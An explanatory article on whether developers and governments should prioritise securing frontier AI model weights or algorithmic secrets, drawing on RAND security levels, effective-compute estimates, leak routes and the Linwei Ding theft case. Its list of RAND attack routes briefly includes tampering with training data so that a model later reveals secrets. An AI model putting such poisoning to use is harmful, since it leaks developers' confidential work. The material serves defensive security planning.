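# Protecting AI model weights rather than algorithmic secrets, and what hardware governance adds

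## Weights, algorithmic secrets and chips, and the argument about them

An AI developer holds two kinds of technical secret that competitors and foreign governments may want to steal. One is the weights of its trained models, which are the numbers, stored in a large file, that determine how a model responds. The other is its unpublished methods for building and running models, known as algorithmic secrets. Protecting either costs money and slows research, so developers and governments have to decide how much protection each deserves. Chips affect that decision because neither secret is useful without them and governments have some control over who gets them.

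### What weights are

Most current AI systems, including chatbots and coding agents, run on neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of small processing units that pass signals to one another through connections of varying strength. A weight is the number that sets the strength of one connection. Training finds good values for the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how an algorithm runs examples through the network and adjusts the connections when the output is wrong. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand. Language models train on trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, according to NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications.

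When training ends, a model's weights hold what it has learned, and they fit in a file. The weights of a frontier model, one at or near the best of its time, take up terabytes. For example, a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes.

Most people who use a model never touch this file. They send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software communicate with the servers. Some developers instead publish their weights, making the model "open-weight". Anyone can then download the file, alter the model and run it on their own or rented computers, and the developer can't monitor what they do or take the file back. Someone who steals secret weights can do much the same.

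### What counts as an algorithmic secret

The fullest definition comes from RAND, an American research organisation, which published a report on the subject in July 2026. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, use the term "algorithmic insights" for new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems, for instance by making them more capable or cheaper to run. The definition covers both the idea and the practical knowledge of how to make it work. It leaves out weights, raw training data and chips, as well as general knowledge that is already public. The insights fall into three groups, and each has well-known examples that are secret no longer:

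- Training methods change what developers train or how they train it. The transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models, belongs here. It has a mechanism called attention that picks out the most relevant parts of the input, and its design makes good use of many chips working in parallel.
- Post-training methods improve a model after the main training run, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and further training on those judgements makes the model more helpful and better at following instructions.
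- Inference and deployment methods make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable in use. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next stretch of text and the large model checks the draft, which takes less time than having the large model write every word itself.

An algorithmic secret may be a tuning trick that takes a few sentences to explain, or a complete training system that runs to tens of thousands of lines of code. Its value does not depend on its size. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the idea behind the transformer is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

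### Why both need chips

"Compute" means computing resources, especially specialised chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs), or the amount of calculation those chips perform. Training a model takes a great deal of compute in one long effort. Inference, which means running the trained model to produce answers, takes a little each time, but a popular model answers so many requests that the small amounts add up. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) gives a reported cost of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4, and an estimated cost of half a cent or less for models of that time to process a thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

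Someone who steals weights can skip training but still needs compute for inference. RAND lists one other requirement, the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network before training begins. A thief may be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

Using a stolen training method takes more resources than using stolen weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the method is valuable only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out, though a thief who lacks them could sell it to someone better equipped. Post-training and inference methods take fewer resources to apply. A small team that couldn't train a model from scratch could use them to improve an open-weight model, but it would still need chips to run the result.

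### The argument for protecting weights first

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, made the most direct case for concentrating on protecting weights in his essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, published on 11 March 2025. "Security doomer" is a half-joking name for someone who thinks nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile.

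Brundage concedes a good deal to this view. Attackers have many ways in and need to succeed only once. States will also spend heavily on attacks. Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant, reportedly cost around a billion dollars. A company that strengthens its defences alone also puts itself at a disadvantage. Restricting access to weights makes it harder for some employees to contribute. Compartmentalisation, which limits each person's knowledge to what their own work requires, leaves fewer people to work on each problem. No leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival when Brundage wrote, so none could accept a measure that halved its pace of research. American companies also could not require a security clearance for everyone involved, because many of their most important staff are not citizens.

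Brundage therefore gives up on protecting everything and looks for a narrower goal. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Algorithmic secrets are easy to keep in one's head and to pass on in a sentence or two. Protecting a large fraction of them will probably cost too much.
2. These secrets are valuable only because people use them on computing hardware, and hardware is "relatively governable". Governments can influence who buys chips, as the United States does through export controls.
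3. They are also valuable only because they help their owner to make better weights or to use weights more effectively.
4. Most computing hardware runs models rather than training them.
5. Weights are large files, and almost nobody needs direct access to them, including most researchers at the companies that own them. Engineers can therefore design systems that let questions in and answers out while making the file itself very hard to remove.

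Brundage concludes that a large security effort, shared across companies and government, should aim to protect the weights of the most capable models, but explains only briefly how the fourth premise supports this. The natural reading is that if most chips are used to run models, what a country or company gets from its chips depends heavily on whose weights it can run, and a rival that learns a method may still lack the best model.

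Brundage illustrates the scale behind the fifth premise by imagining someone writing out a trillion weights by hand at one per second. This would take about 32,000 years, not the hundreds of thousands given in the essay, but the point still holds. Computers copy files far faster, but engineers can limit how fast data leaves a building, whereas they have no comparable way to limit what an employee remembers.

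Brundage wants stealing weights to cost much more than recreating them, but does not expect perfect security. The essay's precedents are nuclear weapons, which states guard successfully while keeping them ready for use, and the private keys behind secure internet communication. Billions of people rely on those keys every day without needing to see them.

The effort has to be shared because companies compete. A company that pays for strong security on its own loses ground to its rivals, whereas research that governments fund and companies publish lowers the cost for all of them. Brundage names two priorities. One is confidential computing, hardware features that keep data encrypted outside a protected area of the chip so that even the machine's operator can't read it. The other is openly documented designs for interfaces that let staff use and adapt a model without being able to copy it.

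Brundage's claim is about where to place a large, expensive, collective bet, and he states its limits. Some algorithmic secrets are probably worth protecting, at least for a while. Ordinary good security remains essential, and companies should guard their users' data against criminals and other non-state attackers. Many models don't need strict protection, and the public benefits when developers release some of them openly.

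RAND had ranked the targets similarly in May 2024, when it explained why its study dealt with weights. A model's architecture contains much less information than its weights, so it can leave over a network or in an engineer's memory, and many more people need to know it. Training data often come from public sources or commercial sellers, in which case the developer never had exclusive control of them. Weights combine everything that went into a model, and most work with them does not require full read access.

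The main dissent came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in June 2024 that algorithmic secrets needed strong protection years before weights did. In his view, companies were already developing the methods for far more powerful systems, and a rival would gain more by obtaining those methods early than by obtaining the weights of any model that existed at the time.

### Attackers and security levels

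The cost of protection depends on which attackers it has to stop. RAND's 2024 study sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and matches each with a security level (SL1 to SL5). An SL3 system, for example, can likely stop OC3 attacks. Both scales are cumulative, so each step includes the abilities or protections of the steps below it.

| Attack class | People, time and budget for one operation | Typical cases | Matching level |
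|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups making a low-priority attempt | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
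| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with techniques years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5 |

The classes describe operations rather than organisations. A powerful state may mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year and reserve OC5 for a handful of targets. OC3 includes both criminal gangs and employees who already have access, because defending against either takes a comparable investment, though some of the measures differ. RAND treats the boundaries as thresholds along a continuum, so a real attacker may fall between two of them.

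RAND also makes a weaker claim for SL5, the top level, than for the others. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart all or most of the relevant attacks, but only that one could plausibly claim an SL5 system would thwart most of them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, takes the term and its definition from RAND and sets out requirements for data centres.

To decide what each level requires, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to attack a developer to get its weights. The experts rated how feasible each attack would be for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5, generally assuming the target was an average technology company with basic defences. The ratings differ widely between classes. In RAND's example, an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting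 a weakness in the software that runs a model, while the most capable state might have more than an 80 per cent chance. RAND generally introduces a protective measure at the lowest level where attackers could realistically carry out the attack it counters. It offers the resulting lists as benchmarks for security teams to adapt, not as a compliance standard.

In their 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the scale to algorithmic secrets, keeping the five classes of attack and defining five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. Each ISL builds on the protection a developer already gives its weights, partly because weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. The two ratings can differ. A developer that thinks attackers are more likely to target its weights than its methods might protect the weights at level 4 and the methods at level 2, which would fit Brundage's priorities.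 RAND leaves that choice to the developer and takes no position on which methods deserve protection.

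## What a thief gains from weights and from algorithmic secrets

A thief who steals a model's weights gets a working model at once and can profit from it without doing any research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this benefit "immediate, deployable capability". A stolen method gives the thief a better way to build models. The researchers call this a "generative advantage", because the method can be applied to successive generations of models and adapted to the thief's own equipment. They argue that certain methods are, in some respects, worth more than any single model.

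Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rival who stole the technique before researchers published it would have had no model to deploy, but could have made every language model it trained afterward much easier to use, and the advantage would have grown with each generation. This assumes that the rival had the means to train language models.

### Comparing the two thefts

Researchers often measure a method by the compute it saves. If a new method lets a developer reach the same result with a third of the compute, it helps as much as tripling the number of chips. This gives a formula:

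effective compute = physical compute × efficiency

Anson Ho explains the formula in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Efficiency here includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms.

Suppose a leading developer has 100 units of compute and a rival has 10, and the leader's methods are three times as efficient as the rival's.

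| | Physical compute | Efficiency | Effective compute | Distance behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100 | 3 | 300 | |
| Rival before any theft | 10 | 1 | 10 | 30 times |
| Rival with the leader's methods | 10 | 3 | 30 | 10 times |
| Rival with the leader's weights | 10 | 1 | 10 for training, but it can run a model that took 300 to make | None, until the leader's next model |

If the rival steals the leader's methods, it is still ten times behind because it has only a tenth as many chips. If it steals the weights instead, it can run a model as good as the leader's best, but only about a tenth as many copies. The weights do little to help it train a successor, though it can adapt the stolen model, study it for clues to the methods, or train other models on its outputs.

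A tenfold gap in compute is realistic. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), another essay by Ho. The threefold gap in methods is an assumption that is much harder for outsiders to check.

### How long the gain lasts

The leader keeps advancing after a theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite figures showing that better algorithms increase effective compute about threefold a year, while the compute used to train frontier models grows about fivefold. Together, these increase effective compute about fifteenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still puts growth in training compute at fivefold a year. A more cautious calculation in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives about tenfold a year for total effective compute.

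If the leader's effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, it could train a model with nearly four times the effective compute of the stolen one after six months, and 15 times after a year. A rival that starts 30 times behind and grows at the same rate would match the stolen model on its own in about 15 months, after which the stolen weights would be of little further use.

Stealing the methods instead would cut the rival's lag from about 15 months to about ten. That five-month gain lasts only if the rival's own research then keeps pace. If the rival stopped improving its methods, they would again be behind by a factor of three within a year.

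These results depend on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is much less certain than the growth in compute. Nobody can observe efficiency directly. Researchers infer it from improvements that extra compute doesn't explain, and their estimates differ partly because they measure different things:

- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts progress at about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay the same.
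- *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold a year from the falling price of running open-weight models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.
- In Epoch AI's February essay, Ho makes a best guess of tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looks only at the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has.

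In the example, if everyone's training compute grows fivefold a year, the rival would need about 20 months to train a model as good as the stolen one at the lowest of these rates and seven months at the highest. The rival's supply of chips matters more than the choice of estimate. If that supply did not grow at all, catching up would take just over three years at threefold a year. Weights are therefore worth most to a thief who has enough chips to run a model but can't get enough to train one like it.

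Ho gives a reason to distrust the high estimates, including his own. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the methods behind the later model should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs don't look different enough to account for that. One explanation is that most of the gain came from better data, much of it filtered, written by other models or produced for specific tasks. If so, a thief who took the algorithm but not the data would miss a large part of the benefit.

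### Methods that work better at large scale

The other explanation is that some methods save more compute the more of it a developer uses. The main evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small transformer, changed one modern component at a time, and measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most components improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Even with improvements from other studies, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

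The gains from different methods also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the older baseline design, but testing the improvements together showed a 7.9-fold gain. A thief who collects several methods therefore can't simply multiply the benefits claimed for each.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. Epoch AI reports gains of 6.3-fold for training runs of 10¹⁵ calculations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. When Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the largest models of 2023, two changes made up 88 per cent of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. These were the move from LSTMs to transformers and Chinchilla scaling, a correction to how developers divide compute between larger models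 and more training data.

This changes the worked example, which assumed that the rival would get the full threefold benefit of the leader's methods. In the figures for the transformer, the benefit grew about 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would have gained much less from the same idea. If the leader's secrets resemble the transformer, a rival who steals them is still more than ten times behind. The gap is ten times, as in the example, if the secrets are more like the smaller components, which helped about equally at every scale tested.

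The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because the experiments were tiny compared with commercial training runs and left out most gains from data and post-training. The LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ calculations, and the conclusion about large models extends the trend to about 10²³, about a million times more.

### How much one company knows that others don't

Much of this progress was public, and a thief gains only from stealing methods that one company knows and others do not. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure how much of the progress came from such methods.

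They collected the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They used regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors, to divide the differences in score between four sources: training compute, progress shared by all developers, lasting advantages of particular developers, and everything specific to a single model.

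At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance. The best model of the final period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, took nearly 5,000 times as much compute to train as the best of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B. In that time, shared progress raised effective compute only 7.5-fold.

Methods mattered much more for smaller models. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Among the main developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell fiftyfold, with company advantages and shared progress contributing about equally. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After controlling for developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. A thief who stole a company's methods might therefore still not match its best results.

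The 80 to 90 per cent figure is so high because compute grew so much over the period, so it doesn't show that secrets hardly matter at the frontier. A thief only has to make up for the gap at the time of the theft, not for two years of growth, and even a 7.5-fold gain would be large against a tenfold shortage of chips.

The 61-fold figure is a poor guide to what a spy could steal, however. A developer's advantage in this study includes good data, engineering skill and the use of stronger models as teachers, along with any secret algorithms. Nvidia has the highest figure, and Microsoft, whose small Phi models relied heavily on training text written by other models, is just behind at about 60-fold. The estimates for the companies a spy would most want to rob are too imprecise to be much help. OpenAI's coefficient implies roughly a tenfold advantage over small developers, but its margin of error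 is so wide that the study can't rule out no advantage at all. The same is true of Anthropic and xAI.

Mertens and colleagues also had to rely on outside estimates of the compute behind large closed models, although leaving those models out did not change the overall pattern. They excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and this omission is a more serious limit for this purpose. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first of these models. The method behind it was the most valuable secret of the period among those that outsiders have tried to value.

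### What the o1 method was worth

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Ho and Arden Berg, estimates how much extra compute would have produced the same improvement as reasoning training. Ho and Berg plotted the scores of OpenAI's models against the compute used in pretraining, the main training run. They estimated from the curve that GPT-4o, the likely predecessor of o1, would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions. The reasoning models probably took less than 20 per cent more compute to train than the models they came from.

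In the worked example, a secret that gave a ninefold gain in efficiency would almost have made up for the rival's tenfold shortage of chips. This is the best evidence that a single method can help about as much as a very large purchase of hardware.

The estimate is rough, and a similar calculation for Anthropic's Claude models ranged from no gain to a hundredfold gain, with a middle estimate of about tenfold. The gains were mostly in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. Part of the gain came from letting the models write much longer answers. Extended reasoning made one Claude model produce 10 to 20 times as much text, so anyone who copied the method needed many more chips to run the resulting model. Other companies released reasoning models within months, so OpenAI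 had little time to profit from being the only company with the method.

### Why copying methods leaves a gap

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives several reasons to doubt that a rival could close a tenfold gap in chips by copying everything the leader does, even if one method can be worth a ninefold gain. A rival that learns a method when a model comes out still has to train its own, which might take three months, and the leader keeps advancing in the meantime. The rival must also find out what works on its own systems. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, even though they can learn a great deal from the leaders' published work and former staff. Finally, the leader can copy the rival's methods too, and when both sides adopt a method, the tenfold gap in chips remains.

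Ho writes about ordinary ways for knowledge to spread, such as gossip, job moves and published papers. A spy who took complete code and experimental records would save the rival more time. Theft also helps only one side, because the leader already has what the thief takes. Those differences weaken the arguments about experiments and two-way copying, but the rival still has to train a model with a tenth of the chips.

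DeepSeek is the usual counterexample. Good methods made its final training run cheap, but it needed a large stock of chips to get to that point. Epoch AI estimates that its reasoning model R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use DeepSeek to illustrate how good methods can offset a shortage of hardware. They also note that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3, the model underneath R1, excluded earlier research and experiments, and that analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

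### The claim that secrets are worth 10 to 100 times the compute

Leopold Aschenbrenner put a much higher value on methods in *Situational Awareness*, his series of essays from June 2024. He argued that stealing American companies' algorithmic secrets would be worth at least as much to China as having a computing cluster ten times larger, and possibly a hundred times larger. By comparison, he thought American export controls had raised Chinese developers' compute costs perhaps threefold.

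The calculation starts from efficiency growing by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold. That makes a tenfold difference over two years and a hundredfold difference over four. Aschenbrenner expected further gains from techniques that let models make better use of what they have already learned. The valuation therefore assumes that American companies would be years ahead if they kept their secrets. He thought they would be, because leading companies had stopped publishing their advances and academics no longer contributed much.

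He also made an argument that didn't depend on efficiency. Developers were running out of text to train on, so he expected simple scaling to stop working. Whoever found a way past this "data wall" would have an advantage that a rival couldn't match with any number of chips.

Part of this came true in the first years. Aschenbrenner named reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, as a likely source of the next breakthrough. Reasoning models came from that line of work, and on some tests the gain was about as large as he had suggested. But the lead of several years did not appear. Rivals had reasoning models within months, and Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that Chinese developers had not fallen far behind in capability.

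A shorter lead makes the secrets worth much less. At threefold progress a year, a six-month lead in methods is equivalent to having about 1.7 times the compute. At Ho's figure of tenfold a year, it is equivalent to 3.2 times. Both are well below Aschenbrenner's range, although an exceptional discovery could still reach that range for as long as its owner kept it secret.

Aschenbrenner also predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but the prediction is hard to check because outsiders can't easily tell a stolen method from one that a rival worked out for itself. Either theft or independent discovery could explain the quick spread of reasoning models, for example.

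### Models that can do research

Aschenbrenner ranked methods above weights, but not permanently. He thought the weights of GPT-4 would do little for China without the methods behind them. He most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, because even a rival that had been far behind could use copies of it to find better methods.

AI systems already do part of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates that in October its researchers' coding agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents were much better at monitoring training runs (79 per cent success) than at starting them (35 per cent) or writing the code that serves models to users (25 per cent).

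People still supply most of the ideas. The Russian news site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers credited humans with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pretraining specialists had developed ideas with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Staff thought they were still better than the agents at choosing research directions, though one doubted this would last.

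OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute. A team willing to make that trade values the agents about as much as a 1.4-fold increase in compute. This is only a survey answer, but it suggests that a thief who stole such a model in late 2026 would gain many capable assistants rather than an immediate tenfold advance in methods.

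The assistants could still help a thief recover the leader's methods. Starting from whatever the weights revealed about how the leader made them, they could write code for many possible versions, run the tests and analyse the results. But the tests would use chips, and experiments account for most of the compute that AI companies buy, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI wrote in September that compute might limit research more as agents removed other obstacles.

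In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI models how far AI research could speed itself up without more chips or people. A thief who has research-capable weights but cannot expand a data centre would be in a similar position. Tadepalli separates progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can perform, from progress in efficiency, which is the amount of research that AI gets out of each unit of compute on those tasks.

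In the model, research keeps accelerating only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a rate of return that must be above 1. For efficiency, doubling the total research done so far must more than double the effective compute available for further research. For capability, it must more than double the output that would be possible if compute were unlimited and only the human tasks held research back.

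Tadepalli uses recent data to estimate a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95 per cent ranges of 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Research accelerated without limit in 49 per cent of simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent.

This means the weights give a thief the capability, but the number of automated researchers still depends on the thief's chips and how efficiently they can run inference. Secret methods for efficient inference would therefore make stolen research weights more valuable. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and for training new models, so it probably understates the difficulty for a thief with few chips.

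*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past methods worked best at large scale, but suggests this may be because developers kept adding compute and looked for methods that used it well. AI researchers confined to a fixed stock of chips might instead find methods that get more out of small training runs, which would help such a thief.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, anyone who steals that researcher's weights will also have a way to find new methods. By Aschenbrenner's own reasoning, protecting weights would then come first.

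## How weights and algorithmic secrets leak

A 300-word description of a training method takes up about 2 kilobytes. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, about 500 million times as much. An employee can repeat the description from memory in two minutes, but the weights are far too large to memorise.

Many algorithmic secrets fall between these two sizes. The table below assumes 40 characters per line of code, 500 words per page and an ordinary office connection of 100 megabits per second.

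| What a thief takes | Approximate size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-word description of a method | 2 kilobytes | Under a thousandth of a second |
| 50,000 lines of code | 2 megabytes | A sixth of a second |
| 2,000 pages of text | 6 megabytes | Half a second |
| A trillion weights at one byte each | 1 terabyte | 22 hours |

Nobody could memorise 50,000 lines of code either, so a thief has to copy them, which may leave a trace. But the copy is so small that limits on outgoing data would hardly delay it. If a data centre limited outgoing data so that a terabyte took 100 days to leave, the code could still get out in 17 seconds.

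Size protects weights only while they stay behind a connection that the developer controls, because a terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. At the second level of RAND's scale and above, developers therefore keep weights on servers and off laptops, which rules out whole categories of attack. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think isolating algorithmic secrets in the same way would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible. Researchers need these secrets every day in code, documents and conversation.

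### What makes an algorithmic secret easy to steal

Some algorithmic secrets are much more exposed than others. RAND's 2026 report lists four properties that make the difference:

- Size and complexity matter because one person can remember a short idea or pass it on, whereas a complicated engineering system is harder to take.
- Access matters because every employee or contractor who needs the secret is another person who could leak it. A small team can keep some methods to itself, but others have to reach the engineers who put them into practice.
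- The medium may be source code, a design document, slides for managers, a model's weights or an expert's memory. Each calls for a different kind of theft.
- Observability is how much outsiders can work out from a product. They may be able to infer part of a model's design from its test results, its answers and the time it takes to respond. A small change to training may leave no visible sign at all.

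A secret's value to a thief also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how easily the method carries over to other models, chips and tasks. Shelf life is how long the secret stays useful before something better replaces it or somebody else discovers it, which can range from a few weeks to years.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a secret is and how easy it is to defend. Some of the most important ideas, such as the transformer, are among the smallest. If Google had tried to keep the transformer secret, every team that trained models would still have needed to know about it. A custom training system is naturally harder to steal because it is too long to remember and a thief may have to adapt it to different hardware to use it.

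A method such as a training recipe may exist in code, in internal documents and in the memories of the people who developed it. If a developer secures only the code, the method can still leak through the documents or the people.

A partial account can be valuable too. RAND's experts commented on how much a person can pass on in a 30-minute call and on the importance of knowing what does not work. A rival who learns which experiments failed can avoid using compute to repeat them.

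### RAND's study of attack routes

In May 2025, RAND consulted 20 experts on how thieves might get algorithmic secrets. Ten came to a two-day workshop in San Francisco and ten took part remotely. The experts judged whether each of the five classes of attacker could use each route, and RAND's researchers interviewed eight experts in more depth.

The resulting list has 44 routes in nine groups. Four groups cover ways to break into computer systems: running unauthorised code, misusing passwords and other credentials, undermining access controls, and bypassing them. The other five cover human sources, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, surveillance and other access to data or networks, and weaknesses specific to AI systems.

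RAND carried over 38 of the routes from its earlier study of weights and added six for algorithmic secrets. Three of the new routes involve watching or listening to people at work. Another involves former employees who know the secret, and a fifth involves drawing staff who know it into talking about it. The last involves tampering with training data so that a model later reveals secrets.

The additions are there because people can communicate a method in words or pictures. A hidden microphone might help with one step of a long operation to steal weights, but it could capture an entire algorithmic secret in one meeting. Researchers also work at home, in shared offices and at conferences, where their employer has little control over who can see a screen or overhear a conversation.

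The experts ranked human sources as the greatest concern, including bribery, extortion, and employees who let something slip at a party or in a conference talk. Technical controls can't do much about these leaks. The experts also thought that even an amateur could use several of the routes, such as badly configured systems and former employees, because they depend on the developer's mistakes rather than the attacker's skill.

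Companies' own AI tools could also undermine compartmentalisation, even if nobody intends harm. For example, a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase might show an employee material from a project they don't have permission to see.

The ranking reflects expert opinion about what attackers could do rather than recorded attacks. Most of the panel came from security, and it included three specialists in human-source attacks but only one each in supply-chain attacks, AI research and AI safety. A different panel might have ranked the groups differently, although RAND reports overwhelming agreement that insiders and human intelligence operations are among the main risks.

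### The theft of Google's AI files

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, produced a detailed public record of an insider taking AI secrets. According to the US Department of Justice's January 2026 press release *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. He downloaded it to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

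During this time Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors also said he had an intern use his ID card at Google while he was in China, to make him appear to be at the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

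The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. The Justice Department's list of the stolen secrets does not include model weights. RAND's definition of algorithmic secrets excludes chips but arguably covers the software know-how.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions in August. Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the trade-secret convictions.

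Each of those seven counts carried a maximum of ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year, Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Chhabria also ordered Ding to pay about $189,000 in restitution.

The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, three related companies and a start-up programme that had invested in Zhisuan. China's commerce ministry objected and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

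The theft took no advanced hacking because Ding had legitimate access to the files, which he moved over about 11 months. Prosecutors could prove what he took because he copied documents, which left records of uploads and downloads. An engineer who remembered a few important design decisions and described them to a new employer would have left much less evidence.

The trial revealed little about what the files were worth to anyone else. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). His lawyers said Zhisuan no longer existed by the time of the sentencing.

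### Staff who change employers

Algorithmic secrets also spread without anyone stealing a file. Brundage notes that people move between AI companies all the time and bring secrets with them.

Researchers move in both directions between companies with a lot of compute and companies with less, but the richer companies can offer more. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. It suspects that pay is part of why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. Job moves may therefore spread secrets faster among American companies than from the United States to China.

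A dispute between OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, illustrates how hard it is for employers to stop this. In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of about 20 early engineers on its Grok model. According to the San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025), xAI alleges that after accepting a job at OpenAI, Li copied confidential documents from his work laptop to a personal system three days before he resigned. The company also alleges that he deleted logs to hide the copying and later admitted taking the material.

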